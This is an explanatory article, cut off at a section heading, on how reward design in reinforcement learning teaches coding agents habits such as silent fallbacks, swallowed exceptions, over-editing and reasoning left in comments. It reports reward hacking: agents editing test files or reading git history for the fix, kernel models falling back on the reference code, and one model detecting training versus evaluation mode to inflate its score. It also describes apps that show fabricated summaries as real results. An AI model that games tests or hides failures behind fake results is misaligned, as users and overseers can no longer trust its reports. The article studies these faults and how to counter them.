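# How reward design teaches coding agents bad habits

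## How a coding agent is rewarded during training

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a codebase and run commands to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug. Developers train these models in stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of prose and code, much of it human-written. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks on its own, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

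No procedure can compute whether software is good, so developers reward something they can compute, usually whether the code passes automatic tests. Sometimes they also deduct points for long attempts or add points from a second model that grades the result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls such a substitute a proxy reward, and considers it misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the developers' intended objective. A misspecified reward can teach a model bad coding habits, such as writing code that returns default values instead of reporting errors, or changing a dozen other lines along with a one-line fix. Tracing such a habit back to the reward is often hard and requires some knowledge of what happens in a single training step.

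### One training step

A training step begins with a task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes building tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a code repository. A pipeline splits each merged change into the fix and the tests that came with it, then restores the repository to its state before the fix. The tests become a script that returns pass or fail, and the script is valid only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code.

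The model in training then attempts the task several times. Researchers call this model the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the code. Rollouts differ because the policy samples its actions at random. Each runs inside a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and working environment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the coding model for its editor in the same harness that customers use.

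Suppose the task is to repair a function that crashes on certain price files, and the tests check only that the program no longer crashes and still reads ordinary files. Four rollouts might end like this:

| Rollout | What the agent did | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrected the parsing | pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Caught every exception and returned an empty price list | pass | 1 | +0.5 |
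| 3 | Edited the wrong function | fail | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Corrected the parsing but broke ordinary files | fail | 0 | −0.5 |

The last column holds the group-relative advantage, a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

Here the average is 0.5. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, use this form to train Xiaomi's MiMo models, with 16 rollouts per task instead of four. In its simplest version the update moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

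$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (word fragment) that the policy $\pi_\theta$ wrote in rollout $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ is everything that stood before it. Put plainly, the update pushes up the probability of every token the model wrote in rollouts 1 and 2, and pushes down every token it wrote in rollouts 3 and 4. Nothing in the arithmetic separates the sound repair from the empty price list.

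Nothing separates the good lines from the bad lines within one rollout either. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) calls this positive-credit contamination, where miscalculations and detours in a successful attempt earn the same credit as the steps that made it succeed. In a synthetic decision task, giving each step its own credit worked better than giving every step in an attempt the same credit, and the gap widened with longer attempts and smaller groups. Coding rollouts are very long. In Dong and colleagues' main experiment, their average length grew from 46,500 to 69,900 tokens over the first thirty training steps.

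Sharing in the credit of one success is still not enough to make a habit grow. Treat the habit as a single yes-or-no choice, and let $h_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ shows it and 0 if not. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the net push on the habit is $\sum_i A_i h_i$. With the catch-all exception handler in rollout 2 alone, the push is +0.5. If rollout 4 had contained one too, the two contributions would have cancelled, and if all four rollouts had contained one, the push would again have been zero. A test-based reward, meaning one that depends only on whether the code passes its tests, therefore strengthens a habit when the habit is more common among passing rollouts than among failing ones. A habit equally common in both gets no systematic push, and no correction either. (Real updates are messier: they limit the size of each change, and changing one behaviour shifts others that depend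 on the same weights.)

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that if all four rollouts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Dong and colleagues drop such groups. But if the reward also includes a small deduction for length, the four passing rollouts might score 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, and the model can then learn only about length from the group. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns these advantages of ±0.005 into ±1. The advantages in the pass-or-fail group above also become ±1 after that division, so a 0.01 difference in reward due to length would count as much as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor leaves the division out for this reason.

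### What goes into the reward

Reward shaping means adding terms to the main reward to encourage or discourage particular behaviour. Five kinds of component are common.

| Component | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour of the final code on the tested inputs | Readability, needless edits, failures that no test triggers |
| Length penalty, a deduction that grows with tokens, tool calls or turns | The cost of the attempt | Whether an extra check or test run was worth its cost |
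| Linter or code metric | Patterns a program can find in the source text, such as unused variables or deep nesting | Whether the code is useful, and whether a flagged pattern has a good reason |
| Reward model, a model trained to score outputs | Resemblance to outputs that rated well in its training data | Qualities the raters could not check |
| Judge model, a language model prompted to grade, usually against a rubric of written criteria | The listed criteria, as far as the judge can check them | Defects outside the criteria, and runtime behaviour if the judge only reads code |

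Tests can miss security flaws as well as poor style. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark in which exploits succeeded against about half of the server programs that worked correctly. Tests can also be wrong. The Qwen Team found some that checked functionality unrelated to the stated task, and others that expected the original author's typos in the output. A correct solution then scores zero, and the training update makes the agent less likely to produce it.

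Scores computed from source text fail more crudely, since an empty function triggers few warnings. Kadam reports reinforcement-learning runs in which the policy ended up writing trivial code. Reward models have a different bias, toward length. A study by Singhal and colleagues, which Kadam also cites, found that gains in learned reward came largely from longer responses, though the study was not about code quality. Similarly, when the Qwen Team rewarded web pages using judges that looked at source code and fixed screenshots, the policy wrote ever longer stylesheets and scripts. This did not happen with a judge that scored recordings of the page being used in a live browser.

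Designers can at least name a bad habit in a rubric. The grader that Dong and colleagues use lists "redundant fallback logic" as a sign of low quality, which would probably lower rollout 2's score. Designers must also decide how much weight to give the rubric grade relative to the tests. Wu and colleagues let the grade raise or lower a passing rollout's reward by at most $a_1$ and a failing rollout's by at most $a_0$. They require $a_0 + a_1 < 1$ so that no failing rollout, however tidy its code, can outscore a passing one.

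### Two habits in code

A silent fallback is code that responds to a failure by substituting a default or fake result, so that the caller cannot tell that anything failed. Rollout 2 might have written this:

```python
def load_prices(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

A missing file, a corrupted file and a file the program lacks permission to read all produce the same empty dictionary. A later function may then calculate an order's total as zero. Returning a default is legitimate when it is the right response to the specific failure. For example, a program with an optional settings file can catch only the "file not found" error and return its documented defaults. A website that falls back to yesterday's exchange rate isn't hiding the failure if it labels the rate as yesterday's.

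An inline import is an import statement placed inside a function instead of at the top of the file:

```python
def export_prices(prices, path):
    import csv
    with open(path, "w", newline="") as f:
        csv.writer(f).writerows(prices.items())
```

The code above works, but Python's style guide puts imports at the top of the file, in a passage that Astral's *module-import-not-at-top-of-file (E402)* quotes, and the check in Klocwork's *Import outside toplevel* covers this pattern. An import inside a function makes sense when the library is slow to load and most runs never need it, when the library is an optional extra, or when two files import each other and one import has to wait. Python's *PEP 810*, which proposes a dedicated syntax for delaying loading, counts nearly 3,500 imports inside functions in Python's standard library, about 17% of all its imports outside tests, and attributes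 them to programmers who wanted to defer the work. It also notes a drawback, that readers can no longer see a file's dependencies in one place. Python 3.15 adds the new syntax, according to JetBrains' *Explicit Lazy Imports Are Coming to Python 3.15* (2026), so start-up time will be a weaker reason for inline imports in new code.

### Reward artifacts and their neighbours

A reward artifact is an unwanted habit that training reinforces because of how the reward is designed. Both patterns above could be reward artifacts, but they could also have another cause.

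Reward hacking is obtaining the reward without doing the intended task, for example by editing the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that before the system's defences were added, agents read the repository's git history, which may contain the real fix, at rates of 4.6 to 20.5%, and edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4%. An agent that repairs the bug properly but adds a pointless exception handler has done the task, though badly. The distinction is not always clear. Rollout 2 is arguably a hack, since the handler is its only "repair", but a later tendency to wrap working code in handlers would be an artifact of having rewarded that rollout. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines hacking more broadly, as any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, which would include many artifacts. The narrower definition is useful in practice because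 it separates problems that need different fixes, since hiding the git history prevents one kind of cheating but not clumsy code.

A capability error, such as misreading a database schema, happens because the model lacks a skill or knowledge. If tests cover the error, it lowers the reward, so training should make it rarer as the pass rate rises. A reward artifact can stay equally common or become more common while the pass rate rises.

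Habits copied from human code are the hardest to tell apart from reward artifacts. A model trained on Python's standard library has seen thousands of inline imports before reinforcement learning begins. A habit can also come from both sources. In a controlled sandbox, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with sparse rewards could not get past the limits of the model it started from. If coding agents behave the same way, most reward artifacts begin as occasional habits from pretraining, and reward makes them frequent. Judging the effect of reward therefore requires comparing how often a habit appears before and after reinforcement learning, since its presence in the finished model is weak evidence.

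### What it takes to blame the reward

A habit can be called a reward artifact only if tests show that it becomes more common during reinforcement learning, on the same tasks with the same prompts and harness, and that its frequency changes when developers change only the reward.

A rise in a bad habit during training is by itself weak evidence that the reward caused it, because reinforcement learning also changes models in ways that the reward does not explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies models that improve under random rewards, and shows that two checkpoints trained on identical rollouts with identical rewards can respond differently. The choice of training tasks or a change of harness can also shift a habit.

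Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) come close to meeting the full standard in *PreciseCoder*. They trained a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters to debug programs, with passing tests as the only reward. During training, the share of 200 bug-free programs that the model left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5%. They then trained the same starting model with an extra reward term for edits that were needed and that repaired the fault. On a larger set of 1,512 correct programs, the starting model left 30.6% unchanged, the test-only model 19.3% and the model with the extra term 48.0%. The ordering was the same at 9 and 27 billion parameters. The new method also normalises the reward terms differently, so the comparison changes slightly more than the reward.

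Their evidence on over-editing, which means changing more code than the task requires, is more mixed. The average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during test-only training. But on held-out buggy programs, the 4-billion-parameter model already changed 15.3 lines before this training and 13.8 after it, so the test-only reward did not create the habit. It did make the edits less precise, as the share of edited lines that were necessary fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. The extra term raised that share to 64.9% and cut the average edit to 3.0 lines.

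Developers can check whether a reward favors a habit without the expense of retraining a large model, by comparing the scores it gives to outputs for the same task with and without the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation outside programming, after its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose over training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the habit, but it isn't a controlled test. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data as part of the same remedy, so either change could explain a later decline.

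People outside the labs usually cannot run even the easier check. They can compare two released versions of a product and find that a habit has become more common, but they cannot tell whether a change in reward caused it, because the versions may also differ in pretraining data, prompts and harness.

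## Silent fallbacks and swallowed exceptions

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent for a function that looks up how many units of a product are in stock. The agent might write this:

```python
def units_in_stock(db, product_id):
    try:
        row = db.execute(
            "SELECT units FROM product WHERE id = ?", (product_id,)
        ).fetchone()
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
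        logger.warning("Could not read stock, returning 0")
        return 0
```

When an operation fails in Python, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless surrounding code catches it. The `except` clause above catches nearly every exception, so a lost connection, an unknown product number and a misspelled table name all produce 0. Programmers call this swallowing an exception. Zero is also the correct result for a sold-out product, and the warning goes to a log that the calling code never reads. The shop's website therefore lists the product as sold out, and a reordering script may buy more of it even if the warehouse is full of it.

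If the table's real name is `products`, the query fails every time and the function returns 0 for every product. A test that adds a new product with no stock and expects 0 will still pass. Without the `try` block, the same test would crash and reveal the typo.

The habit also takes smaller forms, such as supplying a default value when a program reads a required currency setting. If the setting is missing, the program then produces wrong prices instead of an error.

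A careful caller can't fully make up for this, because the information is gone. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports experiments with an API (an interface for requesting data from another program) that returned wrong results without an error. After extra training on one type of fault, the small language model Phi-4-mini gave no wrong answers on that type when it always picked its most likely next token. But when every query returned results that supported the wrong answer, the model was wrong every time, with all three training methods tested.

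### What users report

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the habit in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. In one example, he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to group a wiki's pages by topic. A good tool for this is the Louvain method, an algorithm that would find groups of pages with unusually many links to one another. Goedecke writes that an agent given such a task will usually add a simpler fallback in case the Louvain method fails, such as sorting the page names alphabetically. The user sees groups of pages either way and may not know which method produced them.

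Goedecke finds silent fallbacks most harmful in prototypes. A programmer can strip them out of production code before submitting a change, but typically doesn't read every line of a prototype and judges the idea by running a benchmark or trying out the result. If the benchmark has been measuring the toy fallback, a disappointing result may lead the programmer to abandon a good idea without having tested it.

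Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, made the complaint famous on 9 October, when he posted on X that he didn't know what labs were doing to language models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He jokingly asked readers to sign a petition for better rewards when exceptions occur. A follow-up post showed a comically cautious division function, and several replies quoted its success message, "Division succeeded without known trauma." One reply said that recent models catch unexpected values and insert fake ones so that a function can never fail, which is closer to a silent fallback. In *LLMs are mortally terrified of exceptions*, a Hacker News thread that nought started about the post, the commenter simonw objected that such code fills up with paths that have never run. A fallback path can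 therefore contain bugs that appear only when something else has already gone wrong.

These are anecdotes from programmers who noticed the habit because it annoyed them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied agents' failures more systematically. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit), documented every failure, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The testing was done by November 2025. They found that agents prioritized making code run over making it correct, and repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user about them.

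Two of their examples come from a journal app with a "Generate AI Summary" button. In one, the request failed, and the agent's code wrote the error to the browser's developer console, where ordinary users never look, while the screen stayed on "Generating…". In the other, the agent had used a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one. The request failed, and the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day…" as if it were a summary of the user's entry. The fixed sentence is fully a silent fallback because it looks like a result. The stuck screen also hides the cause, but a user who waits long enough will at least suspect that something is wrong.

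The DAPLab findings show that the habit occurs in realistic projects and with more than one developer. How common it is remains unclear, because the group reports neither a rate for each pattern nor a comparison with human programmers. The group also didn't study how the models were trained.

### Why a fallback can raise the reward

Goedecke's "best guess" is that the habit is an artifact of reinforcement learning, because code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed during training. He offers no evidence about any lab's rewards. A short calculation with invented numbers shows that this incentive could exist.

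Suppose an agent must write a function that calls a database, and the call fails in 10% of test runs, perhaps because the service is unreliable or the agent misspelled a table name. In 40% of those failures, no test checks the function's return value. The rest of the code is correct, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

Plain code lets the exception through, so it fails the tests whenever the call fails, and earns 0.90 on average. Code with a fallback also passes when the call fails and no test checks the value:

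$$0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.94$$

More generally, if the call fails with probability $f$ and a share $u$ of those failures goes unchecked, the fallback gains

$$\Delta = f \times u$$

A gain of 0.04 is too small to detect in one group of rollouts. With eight plain attempts and eight attempts with a fallback, chance alone would typically move the difference between their pass rates by about 0.14. But training adds up the updates from many groups. With about 370 attempts of each kind (46 tasks with 16 rollouts each), the gain is twice the typical effect of chance.

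How fast the habit spreads also depends on how common it already is. If the policy writes the fallback with probability $p$, and the update uses plain group-relative advantages, the expected push on the log-odds of that choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

This push is about 25 times stronger when the policy writes the fallback half the time than when it writes it 1% of the time. A policy that never writes one gets no push, because training has no example to reinforce.

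Developers can remove the gain by changing what the tests do when the call fails:

| Tests when the call fails | Plain code | Code with fallback | Gain from fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check on the value in 40% of failures | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| A check on the value in every failure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A requirement that the function raise an error | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Checking the value removes the fallback's advantage if the default value is wrong, but it gives the agent no reason to drop a habit it already has. To discourage the habit, the tests must make the call fail on purpose (fault injection) and pass only if the function raises an error.

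Both conditions for the incentive occur in practice, although nobody has published values of $f$ and $u$ for a real training run. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, as a source of reward noise. Incomplete checking is easier to document. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent frameworks to repair code and confirmed 170 silent failures that tests and language-model review were not enough to detect. Those were security failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how many fallbacks go unchecked.

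Developers could penalize code that contains a silent fallback instead of changing the tests. In the example, any penalty above 0.04 makes the fallback earn less reward on average than plain code. If the detector finds only half of the fallbacks, the penalty has to exceed 0.08. If it also wrongly flags 10% of plain solutions, the penalty has to exceed 0.10, because it now lowers the average reward for plain code too. These thresholds don't carry over to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so can magnify even a tiny penalty, including one that a crude detector applies to a legitimate fallback.

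Rewarding honest failure would also work, and is roughly what Karpathy requested in his joke petition. If plain code earned 0.4 for raising a clear error when the call failed, its average reward would rise to 0.94, the same as the fallback's. But if the grader gave 0.4 for any error, an agent with less than a 40% chance of solving a task would score higher on average by writing a function that raises an error immediately. The grader should therefore reward errors only when it has injected the failure itself.

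*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model's own behaviour, ranking success above "fallback" and fallback above error. In this paper, "fallback" has a different meaning. It is an explicit behaviour that the model should choose when it is unlikely to succeed. The paper treats giving the three outcomes high, middle and low rewards as a naive approach and proposes a modified method. It reports good results in navigation, mathematics and Minesweeper, none of which involves writing software.

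### Fallbacks that appeared during training

The closest published evidence of reinforcement learning encouraging fallbacks comes from *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task supplied a working implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the model had to replace it with a faster one in Nvidia's CUDA language. A kernel scored 0 if its output was wrong, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the PyTorch implementation's running time divided by the kernel's.

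In early experiments, smaller models, including one of 7 billion parameters, often called the PyTorch reference instead of replacing it, sometimes through a try-except statement that ran PyTorch if the new kernel failed. This fallback passes even a test that checks every value, because PyTorch computes the right answer. It runs at about the speed of the reference, so it scores about 1.3, while a broken kernel without the fallback scores 0.

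Baronio and colleagues blame the normalisation of advantages for what followed. When a model is too weak to write correct kernels, the hacked ones may be the only attempts that earn any reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies their advantages. In their single-turn training, each task had 16 attempts. If one attempt scores 1.3 by falling back on PyTorch and the other 15 score 0, the hacked attempt's normalised advantage is about 3.9. If eight correct kernels had scored 1.3 and the other eight attempts 0, each correct kernel's advantage would have been only 1.

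The researchers switched to a stronger starting model with 32 billion parameters and gave zero reward to any answer containing a try or except statement. Even then, the model sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the computationally intensive ones in PyTorch, so they also gave zero reward to answers that used PyTorch's functional operators. Banning exception handling is tolerable for kernels, which rarely need it, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that writes online shops, where the program has to respond when payment services fail.

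A more selective remedy is to check which code ran. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a training system for kernels in Triton, another language for graphics processors. One of its models had learned to check whether the program was in training or evaluation mode and to skip its own kernel depending on the mode, which inflated the measured speedup. The system now marks an answer incorrect if it runs no Triton kernel in either mode. This catches a program that always falls back, but a program could still run one trivial kernel and leave the rest to PyTorch. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) also found programs that used the standard operator for the whole computation and never ran their new code. They analyse the program text to see whether execution can reach the new kernel, and use a language model to look for other hacks.

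The same remedy would help with Goedecke's wiki. A benchmark that records whether the Louvain method ran, and counts the run as failed if it didn't, can't score alphabetical groups as Louvain results.

The kernel work has two weaknesses as evidence about everyday coding agents. First, calling the reference is reward hacking, since the model avoids the task, whereas users mostly complain of needless handlers around code that works. Second, *Kevin* says the hacks were frequent but doesn't give their rate before and after training. *Kevin* supports Goedecke's guess by showing a fallback that earned reward during training, but it doesn't show that the `try` blocks in Claude Code or Codex arose the same way.

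### Other explanations

Human programmers swallow exceptions too. Beginners do it to make an error message disappear, and tutorial writers do it to keep examples short. A model could have learned the habit from such code in pretraining, and reinforcement learning might have left it unchanged or reduced it. No published study appears to have compared how often a model writes silent fallbacks before and after reinforcement learning.

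Coding agents may first learn silent fallbacks from human examples, then use them more often because a test-based reward reinforces them. If so, a study that measured fallbacks before and during reinforcement learning would find them rarer beforehand and increasing fastest on tasks where calls often fail.

The reward may instead have come from people, through a reward model trained on raters' choices between two outputs. A hurried rater who sees one program crash and another display something plausible may prefer the second without asking where its output came from. In the Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's post, one commenter called the result "Coding for the reviewer, not the user." A habit that arose this way would still be a reward artifact, but better tests would not remove its cause. Judge models that give credit for error handling could have a similar effect.

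This explanation accounts for the handlers Karpathy complains about, which guard against failures that have almost no chance of happening. The calculation above can't account for them, because $f$ is close to zero for such failures and so is the gain from passing tests. But a rater or judge who likes visible caution may reward a handler that never runs. The test-based explanation could still hold if habits spread from one setting to another, so that a model that learned to wrap unreliable calls also wraps reliable ones. OpenAI saw this kind of spread with creature metaphors, which increased even without the prompt that the reward applied to. Whether error handling spreads the same way is unknown.

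Goedecke mentions that he could be wrong, and that the habit might come from a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) or from a deliberate choice. The prompts that are public count against this. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends a prompt that prohibits broad try-catch blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". That prompt began as the default for an earlier Codex model, and OpenAI refined it using internal evaluations. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of Claude Code's prompt published by a third party, tells the model not to add error handling or fallbacks for situations that can't happen. That copy may be out of date. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* described a move away from firm rules in Claude Code's prompt toward letting the model use its judgement.

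Companies presumably include such instructions because they want fewer fallbacks, but other parts of the same prompt can encourage them. The prompt in the Codex guide also includes instructions to deliver working code, make reasonable assumptions when details are missing, and keep going until the task is done. An agent that lacks an access key might follow those instructions by inventing a placeholder, much as happened in DAPLab's journal app. Researchers could easily test the prompt's effect by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it.

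How people use agents also matters. In *The Coming Loop*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the web framework Flask, complained in June that models still add fallbacks instead of making bad states impossible, and that he saw very little progress. He thinks unattended agents now produce worse code than he was getting the previous autumn. He attributes the decline partly to the harness, because Claude Code may now work for thirty minutes or more without a human stepping in. Each time the agent meets a local failure, it adds a local defence, and the defences pile up. On his account, the code could get worse even if the model's habits stayed the same. His impression contrasts with a claim by Cognition, a company that makes coding agents and contributed to *Kevin*, that one of its own models writes fewer try-catch blocks.

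Some of this caution is correct. A program that copies 10,000 photographs from a failing disk should carry on after one unreadable file, but it should also list that file so that the owner doesn't wipe the disk thinking everything was copied. The published copy of Claude Code's prompt tells the model to validate user input and data from outside services but to trust the program's own internal code. One person who replied to Karpathy welcomed the defensive TypeScript that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, after what they called a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions.

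That reply suggests that a model can become more defensive while hiding fewer errors, so counting `try` blocks before and after reinforcement learning would be a poor test of Goedecke's guess. A better test would make calls fail on purpose and record whether the code reports the failure to its caller.

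## Composer 2: a length penalty and reasoning written into comments

Cursor published part of the reward it used to train Composer 2, which it released in March 2026, whereas programmers who complain about silent fallbacks can only guess at the rewards behind them. Cursor also named two bad habits that appeared during training. The model would start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor doesn't explain what caused either habit.

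An invented example of the first habit might look like this:

```python
def apply_discount(total, code):
    # The discount should come before tax. Wait, does total already
    # include tax? checkout.py calls this first and adds tax afterwards,
    # so no. We can just multiply. What if code is None? The tests only
    # use valid codes, so this should be fine.
    return total * (1 - RATES[code])
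```

A careful programmer might have kept one line, noting that `checkout.py` adds tax later. The other lines are the model's reasoning, which the next person or agent to open the file has to read.

The second habit is less visible in the finished code. Composer 2 has tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, searching the codebase by text pattern or by meaning, and searching the web. Shell commands can also print, search and rewrite files, so they can replace several of the other tools. They probably can't replace the search by meaning, which Cursor runs outside the environment where the commands execute. An agent that uses only the terminal therefore gives up a tool that Cursor built for it.

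### What the reward contains

Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning. It describes the reward for a coding agent as depending on the code's correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. It also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as putting items on a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. (An agent can avoid that last penalty by finishing the work, but also by never making a list.)

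Cursor doesn't publish the weights of these terms or explain how it scores coding style. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to discuss the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview. The exception is the length penalty, for which Cursor gives a formula:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ measures the effort in a rollout as a weighted combination of thinking tokens, tool-calling tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Cursor had already rewarded the first Composer for choosing tools efficiently and running them in parallel where possible. Cognition also used a length penalty when training its SWE models.

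### Why short tasks feel the penalty most

The cost of a little more effort is the slope of the curve:

$$C'(x) = (1+kx)^{-q}$$

If $k$ and $q$ are positive, the slope starts at 1 and falls as the rollout gets longer. A larger $k$ makes it fall sooner, and a larger $q$ makes it fall more steeply. If $q$ were 0, the curve would be a straight line, and every unit of effort would add the same penalty.

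Cursor doesn't give the values it used. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, the formula becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$:

| Effort so far, $x$ | Total penalty, $C(x)$ | Approximate cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

A linear penalty with the same total at $x = 99$ would add about 0.18 per unit. The curved penalty adds almost three times as much per unit near the start and about half as much near the end. Cursor's reason for the curve is that extra effort is more noticeable on an easy task that needs a few tool calls than on one where the agent makes hundreds.

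This affects whether an agent checks its work. Suppose Cursor multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before subtracting it from a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and that running a check took one unit of effort. At $x = 3$, the check would lower the reward by about 0.005, so it would be worth running only if it raised the chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. At $x = 99$, it would need to raise the chance by only a tenth of a point. On a small fix that the agent already gets right 99.8% of the time, no check could raise the chance enough to offset the added penalty, even if a user would gladly wait for it. A second edit that only made the code tidier would also lower the reward.

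The pressure to be brief is greatest on short tasks only when measured per unit of effort. If one rollout takes a third more effort than another, the penalties differ by about 0.5 when the shorter rollout has $x = 3$, and by about 3 when it has $x = 99$. With $q = 1$, where the formula becomes a logarithm, the two differences would be nearly equal. Training compares rollouts on the same task, so $q$ determines whether the pressure is also strong on long tasks.

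Cursor leaves unclear whether the length penalty applies to failed rollouts. If it does, and every rollout in a group fails, the one that used the least effort gets the highest reward. The agent could then learn to give up early on hard tasks, which is the opposite of what Cursor wanted. Extra effort adds little to the penalty in long rollouts, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

Cursor credits the length penalty with teaching efficient behaviours, especially making several tool calls in parallel, but doesn't compare the model with one trained without it. Composer 2's rollouts were about as long as those of other models, so the penalty doesn't seem to have made it unusually brief.

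Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, averaged 6.7 minutes per task in measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, cited in the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Claude Code took 8.8 minutes with Claude Opus 4.8 at medium reasoning and 17.7 minutes at maximum. These times are consistent with an effective length penalty, but the models also differ in size and in how their providers serve them.

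### Keeping a small penalty small

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make a trivial difference in length count as much as the difference between working and broken code. Reducing the penalty doesn't help, as the third group in this table shows:

| Group | Rewards | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pass, two fail | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
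| All pass, two are longer | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | ±0.005 | ±1 |
| All pass, with a penalty ten times smaller | 0.999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 | ±0.0005 | ±1 |

If all the rollouts pass and $\lambda$ is the weight on the length penalty, then

$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda\,(C_i - \bar{C})}{\lambda\,\sigma_C} = -\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the penalties in the group. The weight cancels, so developers can no longer use it to make length matter less in such groups. The same happens to a small reward for style. If a judge gave four equally good solutions slightly different marks at random, the division would turn that noise into full-sized advantages.

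Cursor leaves out the division, so the advantages due to length in the table's second group are a hundredth of those due to correctness in the first. The length advantages still add up, because a hundred groups like the second push on length about as hard as one group like the first pushes on correctness.

Such groups become more common as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems during training. Cursor responds by moving to harder tasks as training goes on. For Composer 2, it chose them using simple measures such as the number of turns and thinking tokens in earlier rollouts. It did this to keep improving the model's ability, but harder tasks also produce more groups in which some rollouts fail, so correctness keeps most of its influence.

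Cursor removed a second part of GRPO, the division of each rollout's contribution to the update by its length. This division gives long failures weaker correction per token than short ones. If two failed rollouts each have an advantage of −0.5, and one is 10,000 tokens long and the other 50,000, the update pushes down each token in the shorter one with a weight of 0.00005 and each token in the longer one with a weight of only 0.00001. Among successful rollouts, each token in a short one is reinforced more strongly. An agent trained this way can become brief when it succeeds and long-winded when it fails. Cursor dropped the term following Dr. GRPO, a variant that Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025. The length penalty can then operate without a second, unintended pressure on length.

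Cursor also included rollouts that exceeded the maximum length when updating the model. Some other developers leave them out, and Cursor cites one group that found this made outputs grow too quickly. The model can't learn to avoid running too long from rollouts that are left out of the update. In its own small-scale tests, Cursor found no benefit from leaving them out.

### What could have caused the two habits

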